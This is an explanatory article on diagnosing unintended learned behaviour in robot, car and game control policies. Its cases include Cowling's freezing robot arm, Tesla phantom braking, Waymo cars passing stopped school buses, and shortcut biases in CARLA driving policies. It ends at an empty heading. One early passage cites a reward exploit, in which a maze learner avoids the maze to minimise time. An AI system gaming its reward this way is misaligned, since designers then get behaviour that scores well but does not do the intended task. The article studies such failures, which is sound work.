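# Diagnosing unexplained behaviour in trained control policies for robots, cars and games

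## What is an unexplained quirk, and what would explain it?

A control policy is the part of a robot, self-driving car or game-playing program that chooses the next action from what the system observes. The observations may be camera images, joint angles or the positions of pieces on a board, and the actions may be steering angles, motor commands or moves. Engineers wrote policies by hand for decades. A trained policy is a neural network whose weights a learning algorithm has adjusted until its outputs score well on some measure. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) defines a policy as π: S → Δ(A), a function from states to probability distributions over actions, so a policy can take different actions in the same state.

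Trained policies in cars, robot arms and game programs can acquire habits that nobody designed. For example, some cars slow suddenly on open highways, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a US safety investigation into this behaviour in Tesla cars. Developers can often describe such a habit precisely long before they can say why the policy has it.

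There are three main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded actions of a human or another program. For example, in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) had an operator steer a small robot arm through 225 runs of putting a green ball in a basket, then trained networks to reproduce the movements. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. A simulated arm might try to fit a peg into a hole and earn a reward when the peg goes in. The algorithm looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t, where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a game program trains against copies of itself. A Go program, for example, earns a reward for each game it wins against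 a copy.

At no point in any of this does anybody write down why an action is right. Imitation supplies examples, and a reward supplies scores.

### Why nobody can look the cause up

If a robot running hand-written software swerves, a developer can search the program for steering commands, find the line responsible and read the condition that triggers it. The version history may even show who added the line and why. A trained network has no such line. One of the policies in Cowling's study, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Training adjusted its 4,143,404,816 weights in small steps that reduced an average error over many examples, but left no record of what any weight is for. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal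 Features* that watching a robot fail also tells an observer little about what went wrong inside the policy.

Researchers disagree about how opaque the weights are. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that most neurons in image and language models have one recognisable job. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B left only about 2 to 4% of the units unexplained. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has moved away from its old aim of fully decomposing networks and towards work with nearer safety uses, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Neither source concerns control policies for robots or cars. Even if Cammarata's hypothesis holds for them, knowing what a neuron computes would not tell us which recordings or rewards made training produce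 it.

### What counts as a quirk

In an invented example, a warehouse robot carries boxes down corridors, using a policy that imitates recordings of human drivers. In 4% of its approaches to a doorway, it veers left, then straightens and goes through. Nobody asked for this behaviour, and the company's staff don't know what causes it.

This is a quirk, meaning a stable, repeatable behaviour that nobody intended the policy to have. It remains unexplained while its trigger, mechanism or origin is unknown. Although it occurs in only four per cent of approaches, it counts as stable because its rate and direction are consistent. In a thousand approaches, the policy veers about forty times, always to the left.

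To see that pattern, developers need many rollouts, which are recordings of complete runs of a policy in its environment. If each approach independently has a 4% chance of a veer, the chance of seeing none in ten approaches is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. Developers need 74 approaches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For the same reason, ten approaches without a veer after a software update meant to fix the problem are weak evidence that anything has changed.

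A one-off failure may be due to chance. Cowling ran twelve pairs of tests in which the same trained policy faced the same ten arrangements of balls twice, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed between the two runs. A developer who looks for the special cause of a single dropped ball in such a system may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

An ordinary software bug is in code that someone wrote. A wrong sign in the wheel controller could also push the warehouse robot left, and to someone watching from the corridor it would look the same as the learned quirk. But an engineer could find the wrong sign by reading the controller's code.

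Another kind of odd behaviour is the reward exploit, where a policy collects reward in a way its designers failed to rule out. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems*, give the example of a maze task whose badly specified reward leads the learner to avoid the maze entirely, because that minimises the time taken. The behaviour is odd and repeatable, but anyone can see the reason for it in the reward formula.

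### Trigger, mechanism and origin

A full explanation of a quirk has three parts. The trigger is the feature of the situation that sets the quirk off. The mechanism is the computation inside the policy that turns the trigger into the behaviour. The origin is whatever in the data, objective, architecture or training process made the policy acquire the quirk.

For the warehouse robot, the trigger might be a stripe of sunlight across the floor. The mechanism might be a group of neurons that respond to bright edges and feed the steering output. The origin might be a week of recordings in which a pallet stood to the right of one sunny doorway and the drivers swung left around it. Floor staff could notice the stripe without knowing about the neurons, and an engineer who found the neurons might still not know about the pallet.

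Cowling's robot arm is a real case of this partial knowledge. The arm ran on Diffusion Policy, a network that generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, and it failed to start moving in 106 of 110 rollouts. The policy's commands stayed close to the starting pose, so the motors were following them. The training recordings opened with a median of 2.8 seconds in which the operator had not yet moved. When Cowling cut this pause and trained again, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 rollouts. On the simplest reading, then, the trigger is the starting pose. The origin is the pause in the recordings.

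The mechanism is still unknown. Trained on the same uncut recordings, SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, froze in 94 of 200 rollouts, while π0.5 and a network called ACT never froze in 610. Cowling suggests that freezing depends on how far ahead each policy predicts. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of movement, which is shorter than the typical pause, so for the first frames of most recordings the correct answer in training is to stay completely still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the start of the movement. This explanation fits these three policies but not π0.5, which also predicts about 1.6 seconds and never froze.

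Many quirks are thought to come from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason the action is right. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes a picking robot whose training images always pair an object with the same background texture. If u is the object's shape and pose, v is the texture and a is the action, a policy free of the shortcut satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), meaning that the texture does not affect the action once the object's shape and pose are given. Training can favour v when v is easier to learn, even if u predicts the right action better.

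Test scenes that keep the pairing cannot expose this. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) therefore puts the cue for one task beside the instruction for another and counts how often the robot attempts the task that belongs to the cue. The equivalent in the warehouse would be to test with sunlight but no pallet, and with a pallet but no sunlight.

### The counterfactual test

The story about the sun and the pallet is plausible, and plausibility is cheap. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect reports of standard methods yielding sensible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title recalls a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead fish, analysed in the usual way, appeared to show responses to human emotions.)

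Anyone who claims to have explained a quirk should therefore be able to name a change that would have removed it. For a claim about the trigger, that means a change to the scene; for a claim about the mechanism, a change inside the network; and for a claim about the origin, a change to what went into training, followed by new training. A hand-written rule that forbids left turns near doorways would also stop the veer, but it would do so even if the story about the pallet were false. Such a rule is a patch, a change that suppresses a quirk whether or not anyone knows the cause.

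How much such a test can prove depends on the question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate three kinds of causal claim. They write about language models, but the distinction carries over easily:

- Association: do veers tend to occur when there is sunlight on the floor?
- Intervention: if someone covers the window, do veers become rarer?
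- Counterfactual, in the strict sense: on this particular approach, yesterday morning, would the robot have gone straight without the sunlight?

Evidence for one kind of claim does not by itself establish another. A simulator that can replay yesterday's approach exactly, but without the sunlight, comes close to showing whether the sunlight caused the robot's behaviour that time. In a real corridor, developers usually have to settle for comparing how often the behaviour occurs over many approaches with and without sunlight.

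By that standard, Cowling's evidence on the idle lead-in is strong, though it has weaknesses. An uncut policy that Cowling retrained and tested alongside the cut ones froze in 9 of 10 rollouts, which rules out a change in the equipment. But the main groups ran on different days, and two further uncut policies, trained with a running average of their weights, froze in only 8 of 20 rollouts. Cowling does not interpret that result. The idle lead-in therefore makes freezing far more likely but does not guarantee it.

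Choosing ACT would also have prevented the freezing, without any change to the recordings. A developer could therefore reasonably name either the data or the choice of policy as the cause, but should state what was held fixed.

### Where a cause can sit

For the warehouse robot, a list of suspects might look like this.

| Possible home of the cause | What it could be in the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
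| Sensors and hardware | The camera points two degrees off centre |
| Surrounding hand-written code | The route planner shifts its target point near doorways |
| Data | Drivers in the recordings swung left around a pallet |
| Objective | The error measure treats a small swerve as equally minor in a doorway and in an open hall |
| Architecture | The network shrinks its images until thin door frames vanish |
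| Training process | Training stopped before the rarer doorway scenes had much effect |
| Seed | A second training run, with different random starting weights, has no veer |
| Human operators | Staff park trolleys to the right of doorways at shift change |

The entries overlap. The pause in Cowling's recordings was an operator's habit before it was a property of the data.

The seed is the easiest of these to overlook. It fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and runs that differ only in seed can yield different policies. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 recordings, and the four policies froze in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten rollouts. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some seeds produced policies that turn a peg around by dropping it above the hole and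 grasping it again, a trick that works in simulation but is fragile on a real robot. The paper's remedy, which does not explain the trick, was to train with several seeds and keep the policy that succeeded most often when noise was added to its actions.

If a developer edits the data, retrains once and sees the quirk disappear, the cause may be a luckier random seed rather than the edit. Hussing and colleagues warn that debugging becomes unreliable for this reason.

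### Closed loop

A control policy works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next observation, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not alter the next. Many robot policies open the loop briefly by outputting a batch of actions and carrying it out before taking in new observations. In Cowling's setup, ACT ran this way for about 3.3 seconds at a time. After each batch, the policy has to continue from wherever that batch left the robot.

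Small errors can therefore compound. A policy trained by imitation has examples only of situations its human demonstrators got into. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a slight error puts the robot in a somewhat unusual situation, where the policy's output is less reliable and the next error tends to be larger. If every step magnified the deviation by 10%, one millimetre would become about twelve centimetres after fifty steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows formally that a policy's error when running by itself can be exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrators' recordings.

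This also makes the evidence harder to interpret. By the time the warehouse robot's veer is visible, the camera is recording the doorway from an angle that no driver ever produced, and the planner is issuing corrections. Most of the abnormal readings in the log are therefore consequences of the veer rather than its cause. Detecting that something has gone wrong is a separate task from finding out why, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops different tools for each.

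Reinforcement learning adds another feedback loop during training, because the policy's actions determine the experience it learns from next. Lambert and colleagues describe the current weights, the stored experience and the environment as so intertwined that it is hard to trace the cause of a failure or a success. If the warehouse robot had learned by trial and error and had happened to lean left in the first hour, it would have practised more on the left side of the corridor, and later versions would have learned from that practice.

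## What have cases on public roads shown?

Some of the fullest public records of unexplained behaviour are about cars, because US law requires manufacturers to answer questions from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA investigates possible safety defects and oversees recalls. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), determines the probable cause of particular incidents and recommends changes. Their files cover Tesla cars that brake on an open road and driverless Waymo taxis that drive past stopped school buses.

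A driving system has to detect what is around the car, predict what other road users will do and choose a path. Tesla and Waymo use trained networks for some of this work and hand-written code for the rest. Readers of the public files often can't tell which was at fault. An unexplained habit in either company's cars could be a quirk of a trained policy, an ordinary bug, or something that arises only when the learned and hand-written parts interact.

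### Phantom braking in Tesla cars

NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. It covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The complaints concerned adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, and the more automated modes, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

In the typical complaint NHTSA describes, the car was travelling at highway speed with no vehicle ahead in its lane when it lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, or about a third of the acceleration due to gravity. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no crashes.

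Drivers sent 1,182 complaints to NHTSA, and Tesla had another 25,731 reports. After NHTSA removed duplicates, about 25,900 remained. The agency lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers but does not state which reports they belong to. If these vehicles account for all the reports, the average affected car produced about seven, and only one car in two hundred was affected. That would suggest that the reports depend on something that differs from car to car, such as the alignment of a camera, the owner's daily route or readiness to complain.

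The phantom braking occurred only while cruise control or one of the more automated modes was in use, so NHTSA treated it as separate from Tesla's automatic emergency braking. That system works whether or not cruise control is on, and it gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes.

Many drivers reported that the braking happened on fast roads in sunny weather, with shadows on the road. A camera-based system might mistake a dark edge across the lane for an object, but the reports alone can't show that shadows raise the risk, because a great deal of highway driving takes place in sunshine and drivers don't file complaints when a car crosses a shadow without braking. Tesla or NHTSA would have to compare how often the cars braked per mile with and without shadows. NHTSA asked Tesla for data on the physical circumstances of the reports, but published no such comparison. The claim about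 shadows therefore remains at the level of association, the weakest of the causal claims that Joshi and colleagues distinguish. A stronger test would be to paint the shadow out of camera footage from a real event and run the software on it again.

The other clue is that in mid-2021 Tesla stopped combining radar with cameras and relied on cameras alone. NHTSA writes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" this change. The two clues are consistent, because radar measures distance by reflected radio waves and a shadow does not reflect them. A system with radar would have had a second reading to check a phantom obstacle against.

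The timing fits only loosely, though, because the rise in complaints that drew NHTSA's attention began in November 2021, several months after the change. The agency had received 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 when it opened the investigation. It also noticed that complaints rose around public events, including a recall in 2021, media coverage and the opening of the investigation, so the number of complaints partly reflects how much people had heard about phantom braking. The model years under investigation span the change of sensors, so Tesla could perhaps have compared cars built just before it with cars built just after. NHTSA does not mention such a comparison.

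Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 (2022.4.5.1 and 2022.4.5.17) that targeted the parts of the programming that affect unexpected deceleration. The agency does not identify those parts. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

The fall in complaints does not show that the updates worked or that Tesla had found the cause. The investigation opened in the same month as the first update, and about 870 of the 1,182 complaints to NHTSA arrived after that. Some of those drivers may have been reporting older events after reading the news. Others may have stopped reporting because they were used to the braking or had sold the car. NHTSA gives no figures for miles driven with the systems on, so nobody outside Tesla can turn the counts into a rate. Even if unexplained braking did fall this much, a patch that made the car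 slower to brake for anything doubtful could have reduced it without Tesla finding the cause.

The public record contains a suspected trigger (shadows in sunshine, at speed) and a suspected contribution to the origin (the loss of radar), but nothing about the mechanism. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low and reports had dwindled. It named no cause, and added that closing the investigation did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect.

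### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

It is illegal in every US state to pass a stopped school bus while its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, is extended. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel did so in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car came out of a side street towards the right side of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away down the bus's left side. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October, based on a single media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been other cases.

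Waymo disputed this account, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. The company said the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there. If so, the obstructed view would explain much of that incident.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, 25E084, for the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a causal account far more specific than anything in the Tesla file. It runs like this:

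1. The car stops, or slows to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicts what the bus and other road users intend to do.
3. From those predictions it sometimes computes that the car may be in the way of the school bus or of another priority vehicle, such as a public bus.
4. An older feature, meant to keep Waymo cars from holding up priority vehicles, makes the car move off.
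5. The car passes the bus while children may still be getting on or off.

Waymo had added the feature in the fourth step as a courtesy to buses, and it had been in the software for some time without causing this. The second step changed with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and introduced a new method for predicting other road users. With the new method, the software sometimes computed that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing someone, and the feature then sent the car past the bus.

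Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, soon after the wide rollout, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA says they are the same event, and the car NHTSA describes came to a stop. Waymo's engineers discovered the behaviour in October by investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out.

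The timing supports Waymo's account. The evidence would be stronger if the company had reported replaying the same encounters with the old and new prediction methods, keeping everything else the same. Its engineers may well have done this, but the company does not mention it in the recall report.

Waymo issued a hotfix, an urgent software change, rather than waiting for its next regular release. A safety committee approved it on 30 October, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the change, its cars no longer prioritise getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on.

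This repair acts on the fourth step of the account. Waymo does not say that it also corrected the predictions. If it didn't, a car may still compute that it is obstructing a bus, but this should no longer make it drive off. If the repair works, that would be good evidence that the older feature was involved, but little evidence about whether the new prediction method was to blame. The hotfix also came with other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations would not show which change caused it.

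Waymo has named the two components involved in this behaviour and described how the output of one set off the other. It has not made public what happened inside the prediction component. The exact trigger is also unknown to outsiders, because the cars presumably waited correctly for many buses and Waymo does not describe what was different about the others. The behaviour originated in a change to the prediction method, which could mean new training data, a new network, a new objective or new code.

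### Violations after the fix

Most of the evidence against the fix comes from Austin, Texas, where cameras on school buses film the cars that pass them. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the city's school district to Waymo, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo declined.

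Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that updates were in place. The lawyers took this as proof that the updates did not work, but the rollout only began that day and took twelve more days, so the five cars may still have been running the old software. It is harder to explain why Waymo's recall report linked only 12 citations to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, when Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some violations may not yet have led to a citation, or Waymo may have attributed some to other causes.

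On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after every affected car had received the hotfix.

The violations continued. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes a district spokesman as saying that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24, and an incomplete rollout can't explain those four.

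Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Austin's numbers are too small to confirm or refute this. After the 19 violations, five more occurred in the eight weeks to mid-January. If Thanksgiving and the winter holidays took up three of those weeks, the old rate of 1.5 violations per school week would have produced seven or eight in the remaining five or so. Assuming that violations are independent, there would be about a 24% chance of seeing five or fewer even with no improvement.

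Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations, and an assistant chief of its police acknowledged to FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's share looked very small. But he said that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in it affects all of them, and in that respect the 24 violations resemble one driver offending 24 times.

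In early December the district helped Waymo look for the problem. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) describes a four-hour session in which Waymo brought two cars and the district lent a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that his staff had done everything Waymo asked but that two or three more violations followed.

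It isn't surprising that the session failed to settle the matter. A fault that appears in only a few encounters, like the warehouse robot's veer, can easily go unseen for four hours. A parking lot also lacks the surrounding traffic on which, according to Waymo, the behaviour depended. Waymo said the session was meant to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests it wanted to know whether its cars recognise a bus's signals at all. But according to the recall report, the trouble starts after the car has begun to yield to the bus.

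Hafezizadeh's description of the violations also only partly matches the recall report. He said that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, halting and then going on, which is close to the behaviour Waymo described. He also said that some did not stop before approaching the bus. Those cars could still have been following Waymo's five steps if they slowed and then continued, but not if they never yielded.

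### The incident of 12 January 2026

The best-documented of the later violations involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. Just before 8 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

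The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service where people advise driverless cars from a distance. While it waited, another car went by in the lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

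The assistant's wrong answer is the obvious immediate cause, but it does not explain why the car needed human help. The car had stopped correctly, yet something in the software left the status of the bus's signals uncertain enough to call for a human. It is also unclear why the assistant gave that answer. The picture on the screen may have been poor, or the passing traffic may have made the bus look inactive.

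Here the same violation had a different cause. In the recall report, the car drives off because the software computes that it is in the way. On 12 January it drove off because a person told it that the bus had no active signals. Even a complete fix for the first fault would not have prevented the second. Counts of violations before and after the hotfix therefore combine events that may have separate causes, and the total can stay high even if the hotfix worked exactly as Waymo designed it to.

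The NTSB's investigation, HWY26FH007, also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. In its preliminary report of 3 March 2026, the board had not yet determined a probable cause. NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), what role remote assistants play and what criteria they or the software use to let a car proceed past a stopped bus.

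### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. It can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but opening one is not a finding that the earlier recall failed. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, the agency will assess the remedy and try to determine what caused the incidents that followed it.

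NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Bot Mutiny (2026) reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* that the agency has not published the total, which the filing marks as confidential. The filing lists only eight citations from the Austin district, and Bot Mutiny could not reconcile that with the 19 violations reported in the press.

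The fact that a majority of the incidents came after the hotfix is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the two periods differ in length. About nine weeks passed between the wide rollout of the August release and the end of the repair, and almost a year passed between the repair and the query. To use invented numbers, if there were 12 incidents in the nine weeks and 20 in the following fifty, more than 60% would have come after the hotfix even though the weekly rate had dropped by 70%. Judging the hotfix requires knowing how many times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus in each period, a figure NHTSA asked for in its December letter.

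The statement still shows that the recall did not end the violations. The hotfix may have helped the cars that computed they were in the way, but Waymo cars kept passing school buses, and NHTSA says it has yet to determine why.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim and adds that the query covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's vehicles. The period since March includes the summer holidays. A citation in Austin also requires a camera on the bus, a contractor who selects the footage and a police officer who agrees that it shows an offence, so some violations could have gone uncited.

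Even so, eight months without a citation would be a marked change from the previous autumn. The November hotfix did not stop the violations, but if the claim is right, something after it may have. Waymo has not identified the improvements or said when it made them. A change that stopped the violations would be better evidence about their cause than the failed hotfix.

### Which part was at fault?

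Waymo's recall report refers to "features" that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles and to a "method" for predicting other road users. Either word could describe a trained network or a set of rules, as could the report's statement that the system "reasoned" that it should proceed. A natural guess, which the report does not confirm, is that the predictions were learned and the rules for behaviour around buses were hand-written. In that case, the violations came from a new learned component feeding an old rule.

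Where an engineer looks next depends on whether the prediction method was written by hand or is a trained network. If it was written by hand, someone can read it and find the condition under which a waiting car counts as an obstruction. If it is a network, Waymo knows which component produced the bad output but may not know what in the training caused it. The Tesla file has even less detail, since NHTSA refers only to "programming" and does not report whether the updates changed a threshold, a rule or the weights of a network.

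Better records could narrow this down without access to the weights. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo to supply video of each incident, along with the path the software had planned for the car and the movements it had predicted for others. If such a recording shows the software predicting that a stationary bus is about to pull out towards the Waymo car, the prediction is the first thing to investigate. If the prediction is correct and the planned path still leads past the stop arm, the fault lies in the choice of path. If the software has labelled the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle, prediction and path planning may both have worked as intended.

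## How were hidden habits of simulated driving policies found?

Researchers who train driving policies in a simulator can replay an incident as often as they like, changing one detail each time to see whether the car still misbehaves. Nobody outside Tesla or Waymo can do this with the incidents in the public files. Most of the researchers discussed here use CARLA, a simulator with towns, traffic, weather and pedestrians. Their policies learn by imitating an "expert", which is usually a hand-written program that reads the exact position of every object from the simulator.

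### Changing one thing in the scene

The basic method is input perturbation, in which researchers let a fixed policy plan a path, change one thing in the scene and let it plan again. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues measure the effect as the average of ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖, where Xₜ and Yₜ are the positions planned for time t before and after the change. If the policy uses random numbers, researchers must also fix those so that any shift in the path comes from the change.

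Perturbation tests can identify what triggers a habit but not where it came from, because the results depend only on the finished policy. Two teams could train policies on different recordings and end up with the same function, and every perturbation would give the same result for both. For the same reason, the tests reveal little about how the policy produces the habit internally.

Camera images are hard to edit cleanly. Yang and colleagues erased pedestrians from real street scenes and filled in the background, but a separate detection program still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the edited images. To measure how much the policies' plans move for no good reason, they also darkened the scenes to resemble night. For all six policies, darkening the scene moved the plan further than removing the pedestrian did. Three of the policies planned to go faster in the dark, where a careful driver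 might slow down.

In 787 combinations of scene, speed and policy, the policy's plan with the pedestrian removed from the scene passed within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. When the pedestrian was put back, the policy really avoided them in only 15 of those combinations. The policies only made plans and never drove the car, so these figures don't show how often they would have hit someone.

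### Copying the effects of an action

Researchers have known about some of the habits they now look for since 2019. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine a policy that learns to drive from camera footage that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for more than an instant, the light is on in most frames where the driver is braking, and a policy that brakes whenever the light is on will match the recordings closely. On the road, however, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking.

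The same can happen wherever an action leaves a trace in the next observation and the expert tends to repeat its actions. To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on five simple control tasks and video games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. The networks given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played.

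The same pattern appears in another group's results for driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. These experiments trained new policies on different inputs, so they give evidence about where the habit came from, which perturbing an already trained policy does not.

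In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a related habit in CARLA that they called the inertia problem. Their policy received a camera image and the car's own speed. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, usually because it is waiting at a red light. The policy therefore learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating. Once it had stopped, it sometimes never set off again, because not accelerating kept its speed at zero.

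Codevilla and colleagues counted a run as an inertia failure if the car had made no attempt to accelerate for at least eight seconds when time ran out. These failures became more common with more training data. On empty streets in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, policies trained on 10 hours of driving ran out of time in 4% of runs, compared with 42% for those trained on 100 hours. The effect was not uniform, since in the same town in familiar weather the rate fell from 13% to 8%. They suggest that the extra hours added a lot of routine driving and little variety.

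To make the network rely less on the speed reading, they also trained it to predict the car's speed from the image. This raised the success rate on those empty streets from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck. Of two policies that differed only in their random seed, one crashed into other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop when there was no danger.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes repeating a previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion. Not all researchers accept that diagnosis, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that instead blamed covariate shift, where the policy's own driving leads it into situations unlike the recordings. The two explanations are hard to separate because a misleading cue does little harm until the policy's own actions break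 the link between the cue and the right action.

### Steering by the next navigation point

By 2023, the best CARLA policies completed most of their routes. This was puzzling because they had learned from fixed recordings, so small steering errors should have compounded until the car left the road. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) traced their success to the navigation input, a series of map locations called target points, which were in the centre of the lane and about 30 metres apart.

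Researchers trained two versions of a driving policy called TransFuser, one given target points and the other given plain commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them. The version with commands completed 56% and went off route 0.86 times per kilometre. The researchers then forced the car out of its lane, and its new plan led straight to the nearest target point.

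The expert's path in the recordings always passes through the target points, so the policy can learn the shortcut of heading for the next one. This works well when the point is close, because it brings the car back to the middle of the lane. But when the point is beyond a bend, the planned path can cut the corner and cross into the oncoming lane.

Jaeger and colleagues thought part of the cause was a step in the network that averaged its picture of the scene over all locations, which discarded information about where things were. When they replaced that step, collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras reduced the rate to 0.10.

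Researchers had known since 2023 that target points triggered the bias, but Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, explained its origin differently. They found that it survived in a policy with a better representation of the scene, and blamed the way the network received its directions. In their account, a single target point gave too little information about the route, and it entered through a small module near the end of the network. Removing that module raised the driving score on one benchmark from 34.05 to 40.70. The cars also strayed from their routes more often, which makes sense if the target points had been pulling them back.

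The other habit Jaeger and colleagues found was that TransFuser drove at speeds between the four their expert aimed for (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h). TransFuser planned by predicting where the car would be at fixed times, and it could make only one prediction. At a green light that might change, the expert might continue or have to stop, and TransFuser's prediction fell between the two. It therefore slowed down at some green lights, although it had no rule for doing so.

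The unexplained slowing turned out to be useful. The researchers built a version of the policy that estimated a probability for each of the expert's speeds. The car hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre when it drove at the most probable speed and 0.83 times when it drove at the probability-weighted average speed, compared with 0.70 for the original policy. A developer who treated the slowing as a fault and removed it could have made the policy more dangerous.

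### PlanT 2.0 and the traffic cones

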